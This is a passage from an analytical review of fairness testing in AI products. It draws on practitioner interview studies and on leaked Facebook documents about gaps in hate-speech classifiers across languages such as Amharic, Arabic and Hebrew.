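The fourth rule was to put important customers or markets first. A member of the fraud-detection team said that if an organization talks only about business performance, the project will favour the groups that matter most to the business. The people whose transfers the system blocks may not be in those groups, since they do not pay for the system.

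These answers came from a planning exercise, so they show how practitioners reason, not which groups their companies tested. Teams would need such rules even without launch pressure, because they have to test some group first. With a shorter schedule, a team tests fewer of the groups on its list. If it has time for only two of ten, the eight it ranked lowest go untested, whereas with time for all ten, the ranking affects only how long each group waits.

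### Market tiers and the order of launches

Participants on almost every team said that their organizations used market tiers to decide where to launch first. A manager on the text-prediction team said that launches usually began with English in the United States and Canada, followed by other languages in three tiers ranked mostly by business opportunity. A technical manager on the document-summarization team said that some language choices were strategic and others opportunistic, and that a company might invest in a new language even without a clear market signal.

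Participants described tiered launches that followed market strategy and did not appear to depend on disaggregated evaluations. In principle, tiers could help with testing, because a team that enters one group of markets at a time can study each group and apply what it learns to the next.

Companies can rank languages on other grounds. When Google's keyboard team decided to add hundreds of languages, it asked whether people would type in them. Van Esch and colleagues explain that a keyboard made less sense for a community with low literacy, little access to technology or no demand for writing in its language, and that speech recognition might serve such a community better. By 2019 Gboard, Google's keyboard, supported more than 900 language varieties. A company that sells subscriptions may find this approach harder to copy, because Gboard is free, comes with many Android phones and does not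 have to earn back its costs in each language.

The manager who described the three tiers also feared that they would widen inequality. If a feature makes people more productive and speakers of a third-tier language get it two years late, they fall further behind people who already had an advantage. For example, if the feature would save an office worker ten minutes a day, the worker loses about 73 hours over the two-year delay, assuming 220 working days a year.

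This fear partly supports launching faster, because adding a release gate for every locale may make speakers of third-tier languages wait even longer. But access is worth less to people if the product works badly for them, and Madaio and colleagues accept the manager's argument only on the assumption that the system helps. Whether to add the gate depends on how bad the undetected failures are and how long the test takes, since a three-week test adds little to a two-year wait.

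The two-year example also complicates the claim about launch pressure. The text-summarization team was launching everywhere at once, while the text-prediction team expected to take years to reach some languages. A company could use those years to collect test data in the third-tier languages. If it does not, that is probably because its staff have moved on to other launches or because nobody has asked them to test, and slower launches would solve neither problem.

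### Paying for the tests

Participants said that teams would have to secure a budget for testing. The manager who had been told to ship faster explained that the document-summarization team had set aside no money for additional testing that required new data or labels, so it would have to plan for that in advance. A technical manager on the second text-prediction team said that testing depended mainly on funding from vice-presidents. The manager added that a disaggregated evaluation does not noticeably help a colleague whose goal is a larger market share.

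Several teams said that to get money for an evaluation, they had to show their leaders evidence that the product harmed some group, but the best evidence would come from the evaluation itself. A member of the résumé team felt able to explain what might go wrong but had no success story to offer, ideally one in which a team had measured a disparity, collected more data and fixed the problem.

A small pilot could easily give false reassurance. With 85 items from each group, it would miss a five-point gap about five times in six, and a manager could take the result as proof that the product is fair. A pilot is more useful for finding very large gaps. It can also show that the team can collect the data, which may be harder to prove to a legal department.

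Evidence of a disparity might persuade some executives to pay for more tests, but it might lead others to stop looking. Andrus and colleagues heard from practitioners whose companies feared legal liability if they discovered discrimination and had no clear plan to correct it. Other practitioners had to justify their fairness work by its expected effect on business targets, and the work sometimes stopped when they failed to.

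When a team needs evidence of a problem to get a testing budget, and a budget to gather that evidence, entering a new market can make it harder to start. In an established market, complaints, press coverage and outside research may supply the first evidence without company funding. Before a launch there are no users to complain, and if the product then works badly, many people may stop using it without saying why.

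Participants wanted senior management to step in. A member of the text-clustering team said that immediate managers took an interest only when senior management did. The same person alluded to what had happened to ethics researchers elsewhere, which Madaio and colleagues take to mean Google's dismissal of the leaders of its AI ethics team. An applied scientist asked for a company-wide list of groups that every product should serve well, which each team could then adapt. Someone on the résumé team proposed a central store of test data.

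Central support would spread the costs and might overcome the limits of local budgets. It would suit some products better than others, because a fraud detector and a chatbot need different data, and the relevant groups vary by country. The researchers suspect that some participants also hoped to hand over responsibility for difficult choices.

### What participants reported and what the researchers inferred

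Madaio and colleagues report that participants on every team felt pressure to expand into new places, and that they saw its effects on nearly every decision in the design of an evaluation. The published quotations give limited support for claims this broad. Nearly all the explicit quotations about speed come from one manager, who was told to "ship more faster". The researchers quote one text-prediction team more than any other, and they do not quote the managers of the security and speech-to-text products.

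The researchers also use that one manager's remarks to interpret what other teams told them. For example, a member of the résumé team said the hardest problem was getting data that resembled the setting where people would use the product. The researchers add that incentives for rapid deployment made the problem worse. They may be right, since each new setting calls for new data, but the team member mentions neither deadlines nor expansion in the quotation.

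Pressure to expand into new markets also differs from pressure to release quickly. A company that enters 40 locales over eight years still has to find out which groups are marginalized in each, while one that releases a new model every month in a single country has little time to test, even if it never enters a new market. Participants described both kinds of pressure, and the study cannot separate their effects.

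The researchers infer from the market tiers that evaluations may follow the same order as launches, leaving people in lower-tier markets last in both. This is reasonable, but they did not examine any test schedules. They also warn that a company-wide list of demographic groups could impose the same categories on every country. A list drawn up in the United States might put race near the top and omit caste, which would be a serious gap in India.

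Most broadly, the researchers infer that responding to local conditions takes slow, careful work that is fundamentally at odds with rapid deployment. They draw on the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who distinguishes projects that grow without changing from projects that adapt to each place as they grow. They argue that AI development should be more like the second kind, even if that means using new data, retraining models and giving local people a say in whether the product should exist. As an example of what can otherwise go wrong, they cite leaked documents about Facebook's weak detection of hate speech in languages other than English.

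The word "fundamentally" seems too strong, given Gboard's expansion to more than 900 language varieties. During that expansion, its team ran user studies with speakers of hundreds of languages and learned, for example, that some Kanuri speakers around Lake Chad typed the digit 3 in place of a letter missing from their keyboards. A company can evidently grow quickly and still study local users if it pays for the research. But studying how people type a language is a smaller task than testing whether a product works equally well for older and younger speakers of that language.

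The makeup of the sample could bias the results in either direction. The researchers recruited through direct emails, referrals and message boards about AI fairness, so they probably reached people who cared about testing and noticed the obstacles to it. However, three teams gave interviews but declined the workshops, so the workshops may have missed the teams under the most pressure. One of the three was the second text-prediction team, whose technical manager had said it was hard to make time for evaluations without clear funding.

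Six of the seven workshop teams worked on language technology. These teams encounter a new language in almost every new market, whereas a team building a fraud detector, for example, may be able to reuse more of its tests. The findings could therefore overstate how much extra testing other products need when they expand.

Most importantly, the teams planned evaluations but did not carry them out during the study. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites the study as finding that evaluations routinely stall over which metric to trust, which groups to analyse and how much data is enough. The workshops revealed uncertainty about metrics and groups, as well as a shortage of data, but they could not show where a real evaluation would have stalled. A team could struggle with all three questions even without a deadline.

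The study also had no comparison group of teams with more time, so it cannot show whether those teams, at the same companies, would have completed evaluations or run into the same privacy rules and lack of budget. Madaio and colleagues call for larger studies, observation of teams over time, and research at organizations that require disaggregated evaluations.

The small sample is normal for this kind of research. Interview studies of responsible AI work average 27 participants, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026). The age of the ten-team study matters more, because the researchers completed it in 2021 and practitioners in studies published since 2023 more often describe established procedures for fairness testing.

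## Other interviews and surveys of AI practitioners

Practitioners outside the ten teams also feel short of time for fairness work. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of responsible AI in industry, which covers fairness along with privacy, transparency and safety. More than 120 of the studies report that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025, and the complaint recurs throughout that period.

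A study could count toward this total because of a few participants' remarks, and the neglected work may have been a privacy review, so the total does not mean that deadlines prevented a fairness test at 120 companies. More than 120 of the studies also report that even the practitioners responsible for this work often lack the expertise or training to do it. In a 2022 study led by Deng, for example, some participants tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring people's sex when they prepared the data. A team that deletes the sex column can no longer compare its results for women and men, even if it has more time before launch.

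### Time, staff and money

People who test for fairness often have to work within a product team's schedule and budget. If the team finishes its model two weeks late but keeps the launch date, the testers are likely to lose those two weeks. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said their leaders resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

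The clearest complaints about time come from specialists. Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 machine-learning fairness experts from universities and companies for *Pragmatic Fairness*. The experts described settling for satisfactory rather than ideal evaluations because they had to balance competing interests, lacked power or access, and needed colleagues' support. According to Deng and colleagues, participants also named unreasonable time limits as a key obstacle. They could check for bias only superficially and would have analysed it more deeply with more time.

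These experts would probably use a later deadline to test more, unlike the team in the toy model, because testing is their job. A delay may therefore help most at companies that already employ someone to run the tests.

Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI teams were often severely understaffed and particularly short of designers, policy staff and people who work directly with users. A company launching a voice assistant in Brazil would need that expertise to find out which groups the product might work poorly for. Engineers who could run fairness tests are often busy building the main model. Some practitioners said their colleagues avoided responsible AI work and chose projects with more resources.

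Outside experts can fill some of these gaps, but they are expensive and have limited time. In two of the reviewed studies, companies' responsible AI teams wanted experts to help evaluate a model, but the attempts to involve them failed because the schedules did not match and the budget was too small. Startups are even less able to do such work, because they are trying to survive and seldom have a dedicated team.

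### Fairness checks before 2021

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) had already found a lack of time and staff in the first large study of commercial product teams, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 others. Only 21% of survey respondents said their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", while 36% said "not at all".

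Some of the interviewees' teams had no demographic data on individual users and tried to use figures for regions or organizations instead. Each team soon gave up, citing limited time and resources. One interviewee said it would be great to have more people to work on the problem. With more staff, that team might well have produced a disaggregated evaluation, because it had already decided to attempt one.

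About half of the respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had discovered serious issues only once a system was in use, despite earlier user studies. A researcher on a chatbot team explained that the team could recruit only eight or ten people at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of ten people will include nobody from that group about 60% of the time. The team tried to recruit a diverse set of people, but ten people cannot represent many groups.

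In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) used interviews and workshops to design a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. One participant told them, "I get paid to go fast," and added that competitors were "on a weekly cadence".

Slowing a launch could also have personal consequences for practitioners. One felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the company had no checkpoint where employees were expected to raise concerns. Others feared that speaking up would harm their careers. A release gate might make speaking up easier, because an employee who reported a failed test would be following a procedure rather than personally obstructing colleagues.

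Most fairness work at these companies depended on such individuals. Colleagues who happened to sit near each other might notice a problem and fix it. One participant explained that everyone had more priorities than time, and that work outside the official process was dropped first. After launch, teams typically monitored adoption, revenue and speed but not fairness, even if they had tested for it before release. This fits Holmström and Milgrom's prediction that effort goes to the tasks a company measures.

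### More routine testing since 2023

Since 2023, practitioners have described established testing procedures. Deng and colleagues report that some teams began looking for possible bias while still defining the problem their model would solve. Many of the experts Smith and colleagues interviewed had built dedicated testing pipelines. Gianmario Voria and colleagues found in 2024 that testing had become a habit for some developers, especially those whose employers helped them learn to use fairness tools.

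Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, so differences in who took part could explain some of the change. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, although people can come to value ethics more without running more tests.

Routine testing can also be rushed when a company enters a new market, because the company may not yet have the data it needs there. A pipeline might automatically score each new version of the voice assistant by age and gender in US English, but it couldn't do the same for Brazilian Portuguese until someone collected recordings in Brazil and labelled the speakers.

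*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), published after the review's cutoff, found much less testing. It is based on interviews with 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries across Asia, Africa, Europe and the Americas. Only three used explicit measures of fairness for groups or individuals, 11 relied on general measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no fairness evaluation. One participant said that a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%, mistaking an aggregate score for a measure of fairness.

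The two sets of findings are compatible because the researchers spoke to different kinds of people. Smith and colleagues interviewed fairness specialists, while the participants in the 23-country study included data scientists, AI researchers and a professor. Participants in that study averaged about four and a half years' experience, and most worked in teams of four to 12. Fairness testing may have become normal for specialists at companies that hire them but remained rare elsewhere.

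### When fairness competes with deadlines and features

Boufaied and colleagues also asked how participants balanced fairness against performance, usability and deadlines. Sixteen of the 26 left fairness out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, including one who would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness problems remained. The other four treated it as a core value, and some would extend a deadline to protect it.

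| How participants treated fairness | Number of 26 |
|---|---|
| **Against performance, usability and deadlines** | |
| Left it out of the decision | 16 |
| Treated it as negotiable | 6 |
| Treated it as a core value | 4 |
| **Against product features** | |
| Put features first | 16 |
| Put fairness first or gave both equal weight | 5 |
| Neglected fairness entirely | 3 |
| Decided case by case | 2 |

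The first set of answers is weaker evidence about deadlines than it appears, because the same question also covered performance and usability. Of the participants Boufaied and colleagues cite as putting another goal ahead of fairness, four favoured performance and two favoured deadlines. An engineer in Ecuador said that the team always took more time and discussed this with the client, but still did not measure fairness because its main concern was performance.

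When the interviewers asked what made fairness hard to identify or apply, twelve participants named problems with data, such as too few examples from some groups, and four named unclear definitions or metrics. Only one named lack of time. The low figure suggests that many of these teams would have struggled even without deadlines. It does not rule out an effect of deadlines, because a team that never planned a fairness test would not notice that it had no time for one.

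A lack of formal requirements may matter more. A data science manager said that features would take priority over fairness unless someone explicitly made fairness a product requirement. A software developer said the project had involved no trade-off because it had no fairness requirement.

Practitioners' stated values do not reliably predict these decisions. In a 2022 survey by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues summarize, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness above performance. But most participants in the 23-country study described projects that put performance above fairness.

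### New markets as a separate pressure

Pressure from new markets is harder to find in these studies than pressure from deadlines. Deng and colleagues do not treat expansion into new countries or languages as a separate pressure, so their figure of more than 120 studies supports the general complaint about priorities but provides little evidence about new markets. The ten-team study by Madaio and colleagues is the most direct evidence on expansion, although it too does not separate pressure to expand from deadline pressure.

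A few cases from the other studies show problems that can arise when a product is used in several countries. Holstein and colleagues interviewed a developer of an image-captioning system used worldwide. Many customers had complained that it recognized celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. The developer said that adding more photographs sounded easy, but nobody on the team knew what all these people looked like; the developer could recognize Beyoncé, for example, but could not check pictures of a Taiwanese star.

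That team's main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. A longer schedule would have helped only if the team had realized it needed someone who knew Taiwanese celebrities and had used the time to find one. Holstein and colleagues suggest that companies share test sets and recruit outside experts for particular tasks, since even a diverse team will not know every culture its product reaches.

The engineer in Ecuador described a similar data problem. A dataset from the United States did not match Ecuador's Black population, and the model kept making mistakes recognizing Black people there. A disaggregated evaluation in the United States could have included a separate score for Black people and still missed this failure. The company had its own team to create and label data, which suggests it could address the shortage once it knew about it.

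A participant in the checklist study by Madaio and colleagues compared fairness work to internationalization, or preparing software for other languages. The company had no internationalization checklist when the participant joined. Developers wrote code that broke when translated, and the international files disrupted the company's software build every day. Developers took years to make internationalization part of their normal work.

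This precedent suggests that a fast-moving company can learn to prepare for many markets routinely. But engineers have a strong reason to prevent broken builds, which stop them from working. If a voice assistant misunderstands older speakers in Recife, the build still runs, and engineers at headquarters may never hear about the problem.

Companies also increasingly build products on other companies' models, which can leave the information needed for a test split between the two companies. Deng and colleagues note that a model's developer may be unable to see the sensitive user data needed for a bias audit, because the company that built the application holds it. That company may know little about how the model was designed. A Brazilian bank and its American model supplier could have this problem even with a year to prepare, unless they agreed to share what they knew.

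Researchers could separate the effects of deadlines and new markets by following teams that release updates at home and launch in unfamiliar markets. If teams tested less in the new markets despite having the same number of weeks, the deadline could not explain the difference.

### Limits of interviews and surveys

Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were all independent. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research co-wrote the ten-team study, the 2019 interviews and survey, the checklist study and the 2026 review. The review also draws on the three earlier studies, so counting all four separately would count some interviews twice. The 23-country study, by researchers at the University of Calgary, is more independent.

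Recruitment can distort the results too. Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had attracted bad publicity, and they acknowledge that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated to improve fairness. Many of the people they contacted declined because they feared leaks to the press or the loss of trade secrets. The survey spread through personal contacts and social media, so its 21% figure is not an estimate of the share of all AI teams that prioritize fairness.

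With only 26 participants, the 23-country study was too small to establish that weak fairness practices are a problem across the industry. Boufaied and colleagues concluded that they probably were, after finding no meaningful differences between regions. But if they had compared two regions of 13 participants each, the difference would have had to be close to 50 percentage points, such as 85% against 38%, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

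Deng and colleagues found only nine papers with participants from Asia, where companies launch many of their products. Practitioners there may see different risks. In a 2023 comparison by Di Di, US practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners hoped that it would narrow income gaps between regions. If they designed tests around these concerns, US and Chinese practitioners might well compare different groups of people.

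Researchers have mostly relied on what practitioners tell them. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. Practitioners' accounts cannot show whether a team would have spent the extra time on testing if its deadline had been later. An experiment could, but only two of the studies were controlled experiments of any kind.

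Most of the studies also concern systems that make predictions or classify data, and relatively few focus on generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where rapid development may create pressures that earlier interviewees did not face.

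## Leaked documents and company decisions

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave US regulators and Congress more than ten thousand pages of the company's internal documents. They include presentations, reports and message-board posts in which employees discussed how to protect each country from hate speech and misinformation. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta that October.)

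Facebook expanded quickly, reaching 2.8 billion monthly users in more than 190 countries by 2021. Culliford and Heath (2021) reported in *Facebook knew about, failed to police, abusive content globally* that employees had warned for years that the company was failing to police abuse in the countries where abuse could do the most harm. Their report was based on the leaked documents and interviews with five former employees.

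Haugen chose the documents to make a case. According to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, they came in eight sets, each about one way the company had allegedly misled investors and the public. John Pinette, a Facebook vice-president quoted in The Logic, objected that nobody could draw fair conclusions from "a curated selection out of millions of documents". His objection is reasonable for claims about how common the problems were. It is weaker for specific facts, such as whether Facebook had an Amharic hate-speech classifier (a program that flags posts likely to break the rules) in 2020. A single spreadsheet can settle that question, and Facebook replied only that it now had such a classifier.

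A hate-speech classifier is an AI system, so measuring its error rate in each language is a disaggregated evaluation. Hiring more Amharic speakers to remove posts is moderation, and it does not measure how well a company's systems work for Amharic speakers.

### How Facebook ranked countries

Facebook ranked countries in at least two ways. At the end of 2019, its staff sorted them into tiers for election protection, according to Platformer's *The tier list*. Brazil, India and the United States were in tier zero and got "war rooms" where staff monitored the network continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in tier one and got most of the same help. Tier two had 22 countries and no war rooms. All other countries were in tier three, where Facebook would step in only if its moderators escalated a problem.

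The second ranking covered countries at risk of violence, and Facebook revised it every six months. Sissons and Isaac (2021), two Facebook executives, listed the criteria in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk*. The criteria included a country's history of conflict, current events such as elections, the share of people who used Facebook's apps, and growth in social media use.

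These rankings differ from the market tiers that product teams described to Madaio and colleagues, which were based mostly on business opportunity. Iran, for example, was under US sanctions, so Facebook could hardly have put it in tier one for its advertising revenue. Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company followed United Nations principles, under which businesses should consider how severe and widespread a harm is and whether they can remedy it.

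Facebook told Reuters that it considered market size as well as a country's risks when deciding where to deploy AI. Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's former head of policy for the Middle East and North Africa, called the company's approach to growth "colonial" and said it focused on making money without safety measures. He had left in 2017, before Facebook began developing its system for at-risk countries.

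A high rank did not guarantee a country much protection. By December 2020, an effort to place language experts had succeeded in six of ten tier-one countries and no tier-two countries.

### Languages without classifiers

Facebook offered its product in many more languages than its safeguards covered. Culliford and Heath reported the figures below in October 2021, using information from the company and a Reuters check of its website.

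| Facebook in October 2021 | Languages |
|---|---|
| Users wrote posts | more than 160 |
| Menus and prompts | more than 110 |
| Native speakers reviewed posts | more than 70 |
| AI looked for hate speech | more than 50 |
| Rules for users | about half of those with menus |

Facebook had translated its menus into about 40 more languages than its reviewers covered. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Haugen said that the company added languages to its moderation program "usually under crisis conditions" and could then take up to a year to build even minimal systems. Employees also wrote that once a country became a priority, it typically took a year to build hate-speech classifiers and improve enforcement. This fits the claim about launch pressure, because the product was released before the checks were in place.

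A release gate would have solved only part of the problem. Even if Facebook had withheld its menus in a language until it had a classifier for that language, people could still have posted in it, as they already did in at least 50 languages without menus. A voice assistant is easier to hold back because it works only in languages its makers have added.

Facebook lacked some classifiers for countries it considered dangerous. In 2020 it could not automatically detect misinformation in Burmese, or hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages. In October 2021 it still had no hate-speech classifier for Pashto, one of the two most common languages in Afghanistan.

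A single line from a leaked document can mislead. For example, in a document apparently from 2021, employees blamed "our lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers" for Facebook's failure to catch anti-Muslim posts in India. A spokesperson replied that the company had added hate-speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and for Bengali in 2020. Both could be right, because the company didn't add classifiers for violence and incitement in the two languages until 2021, and the employees may have meant those.

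Poor translation also deprived Facebook of the data it needed to improve. The menus for reporting hate speech appeared to Afghan users only in English, according to Dawn's *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021), an Associated Press investigation of the documents. Facebook also lacked the list of Afghan slurs and code words it needed to build automatic filters. Few people can report abuse through a menu they cannot read, so engineers had little data to learn from, and managers might have taken the low number of reports to mean there was little abuse.

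In a leaked note from May 2019, a Facebook employee wrote that spending on outside moderators was running ahead of budget and that the company would have to cut capacity for the rest of the year. Facebook planned to make it harder to report hate speech, partly because reviewers found no violation in 75% of reports. It also planned to automatically close some reports about posts that few people had seen. Although that rule doesn't refer to language, it would probably close more reports from speakers of small languages, because posts in those languages usually have small audiences.

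### Ethiopia

Facebook checked its coverage of Ethiopia before the civil war there. In a June 2020 post to an internal group with about 1,500 members, an employee summarized an audit of how well the company's AI and other signals worked in the most at-risk countries. The audit had found "significant gaps", especially in Myanmar and Ethiopia, according to Mackintosh's *Facebook knew it was being used to incite violence in Ethiopia*. A spreadsheet showed that Facebook had no classifiers for hate speech or misinformation in Amharic or Oromo.

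War broke out in the northern region of Tigray five months later. In March 2021, a Facebook team reported that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities and warned that "current mitigation strategies are not enough". By late October 2021, Facebook said it was automatically detecting hate speech in both languages.

If a classifier takes a year to build, one started on the day of the post would not have been ready until seven months into the war. Facebook would have had to start by late 2019 to have one ready when the war began. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, visited Ethiopia that December and found local groups already worried about violence spilling over from Facebook.

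Facebook was already popular in Ethiopia, and its staff had found the gap and told colleagues about it, so lack of time before a launch does not explain the delay after the audit. The staff needed a decision to make Amharic and Oromo a priority, and people to do the work. Three former employees from Facebook's Asia-Pacific and Middle East and North Africa offices told Reuters that management had not made moderation in those regions a priority or devoted enough staff to it.

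The audit could show which languages had no classifier, but not how well the existing classifiers worked. When Sissons and Isaac described the company's protections that October, their list of languages with automatic hate-speech detection included Amharic and Oromo. It did not include Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, although Facebook had hired people to review posts in it.

Accuracy in each language matters because Facebook acted on the classifiers' predictions before anyone had confirmed them. In a crisis, it might show a post to fewer people if a classifier gave it a 25% chance of being hate speech, and to fewer still if the chance was 50%. But the same score may correspond to a different actual rate of hate speech in each language. If only 10% of the Amharic posts that scored 50% were hate speech, Facebook would limit the reach of nine harmless posts for every hateful one at that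 score.

An outside test in 2022 suggested that the new tools missed a lot. PBS reported that the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove submitted 12 advertisements calling for the murder of Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people, and that Facebook approved them. Twelve advertisements are too few to estimate an error rate, and the test covered only Facebook's checks on advertising. But the examples were extreme, and Global Witness noted that Facebook had publicly said Ethiopia was among its highest priorities.

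Facebook's other goals may also have slowed its response. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, cites an internal document to argue that Facebook preferred milder measures over removing posts because it wanted to protect its engagement figures. If so, Facebook neglected a goal it didn't measure in favor of one it did, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

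Facebook's conduct in Ethiopia is the subject of a court case in Kenya. Abrham Meareg's father was shot dead in November 2021 after Facebook posts accused him of links to Tigrayan forces. In December 2022, Abrham, Fisseha Tekle of Amnesty International and the Katiba Institute filed a petition alleging that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction, but the High Court disagreed because moderators were reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when the petition was filed. The court scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026, nearly four years after the filing, on whether to admit more evidence. Even a ruling against Meta would concern the spread of hateful posts and might do little to settle whether the company should have tested its systems in each language.

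### The share spent on the United States

The best-known number from the documents is that 87% of some kind of spending on misinformation went to the United States. News organizations have described that spending in several ways:

- AFP's *Facebook on defensive over work in 'fragile' countries* (2021) calls it the budget for fighting misinformation.
- The NZ Herald calls it the 2020 budget for developing algorithms that detect misinformation.
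- The National Endowment for Democracy's *Digital Directions* (2021), citing The Atlantic, refers to staff hours and puts the share outside the United States at 13%.
- The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) attributes to Haugen's Senate testimony the claim that 87% of spending went to English speakers, who were 9% of users.

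The differences affect what readers can conclude from the number. Algorithms that engineers develop with American data may also help users elsewhere, particularly those who write in English, but an hour spent checking an American post does not help users in Ethiopia. Spending on English also differs from spending on the United States, since many English speakers live in other countries.

The imbalance is large on any of the first three descriptions. More than 90% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada, so Americans were less than 10%. If Americans received 87% of the resources, they received at least 60 times as much per user as people elsewhere ((87 ÷ 10) ÷ (13 ÷ 90) ≈ 60). Some difference would be reasonable in 2020, when the United States had a presidential election, but it is hard to see what would justify one this large.

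Meta disputes the percentage and has said that most of its fact-checking partners review posts from outside the United States. In 2021 it had more than 80 partners, 70 of them abroad. But the number of partners is a poor measure of how much work they can do. One of the two in Ethiopia, AFP Fact Check, employed a single fact-checker there. Facebook's internal tool showed AFP only English-language posts from Ethiopia until May 2021, six months into the war, when it added Amharic.

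Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, rejected the criticism of the company's work outside the West but conceded, "We need to do more." These accounts don't include Facebook's spending on testing, so even an exact figure for misinformation would not show its budget for disaggregated evaluation.

### Error rates by Arabic dialect

Facebook's employees measured errors in Arabic moderation. Arabic has about 30 dialects, and speakers of one cannot always understand another. Many of the company's moderators worked in Casablanca, in an office that had said it could handle every dialect. According to documents that the Associated Press reviewed, Arabic moderators flagged inoffensive posts as terrorist content 77% of the time, and in one case reviewers wrongly flagged 90% of a set of posts in Egyptian dialect. One document described reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi dialect as "close to non-existent",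 although Iraq had the region's highest reported volume of hate speech on Facebook.

A single score for Arabic could have hidden much of this, and even a separate score for each dialect would average over many differences among its speakers. Enam al-Wer, a linguist at the University of Essex, told the Associated Press that Arabic also varies by class, gender, religion and ethnicity.

The error rates of 77% and 90% warrant some caution, because the published accounts omit the number of posts and how employees chose them. Facebook also found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. That is not the error rate for all removals, since people whose posts broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

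For these reports, Facebook employees did the kind of evaluation that many practitioners in other studies said they could not do. They also identified remedies, such as hiring moderators from more countries and giving them only posts in dialects they knew. In one report, employees urged the company to put more resources into Arabic because of the number of users and the possible harm. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had recruited more staff who knew local dialects but still had more work to do.

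### The review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation

A later review that Meta commissioned partly avoids the problem of selective leaks. After violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that rules on the company's moderation decisions, asked for an outside examination of possible bias in Arabic and Hebrew moderation. Meta hired BSR, a sustainable-business consultancy, which examined internal data, interviewed staff and users, and reported in September 2022.

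BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user and had missed more Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the violence, and on the worst days it had up to ten times the usual number of cases.

BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because Palestinian Arabic is less common and the training data came from human reviewers who did not always understand it. If a Moroccan reviewer marks a harmless Palestinian phrase as a threat, the classifier learns to do the same.

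The bad classifier and the missing one harmed different people. The bad one led to the removal of legitimate posts by Palestinians, including news from journalists, while the lack of a Hebrew classifier left people threatened in Hebrew more exposed to incitement. The second group includes people who were directly affected but may never have used Facebook.

Hebrew also fits poorly with the idea that Facebook gave users more protection in more lucrative markets. Israel was a lucrative source of advertising, the only Middle Eastern country where Facebook had a national office, and a tier-one country for elections, yet Facebook had no working classifier for Hebrew. Hebrew has only about 10 million speakers, against about 400 million for Arabic, and the number of speakers may have mattered more to Facebook than their wealth.

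Some of the disparity came from Meta's rules rather than its testing or staff. US law restricts support for designated terrorist organizations, which are disproportionately Muslim. Meta's rules banned praise of such groups, with no exception for Hamas's role as the government of Gaza. Even a perfectly accurate system would have enforced those rules against Palestinians more often. BSR found no evidence that Meta meant to discriminate and described the bias as unintentional.

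BSR could not calculate an error rate for each language because Meta had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke its rules in each country. BSR also considered the internal figures too unreliable to publish in detail. Even with access to the company's data, it could establish only the direction of the disparity, not its size.

### What Meta measured afterwards

Meta responded to the review by launching a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, but it seems to have tested its Hebrew moderation less systematically than its Arabic moderation. In 2024 a former employee gave the Guardian internal documents about a system in which experts recheck moderation decisions to produce an accuracy score. The system covered languages including English, Spanish, Arabic and Thai. For some Hebrew decisions, staff had called scoring "unfeasible" because of an "absence of translation". The former employee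 attributed this to a shortage of Hebrew-speaking reviewers. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew speakers.

The company built the feature before it had a routine way to test it, even though an outside review had just drawn attention to the language. European law now requires large platforms to report the accuracy of their moderation in each official EU language, but Hebrew and Arabic are not official EU languages.

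In its final update on the review, *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025*, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it said it was already following before the review. In November 2024, Meta launched a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. That was more than two years after BSR's report and three years after journalists published the error rates for Egyptian posts. Meta said it expected fewer errors, but the update contains no error rates by dialect from before or after the change.

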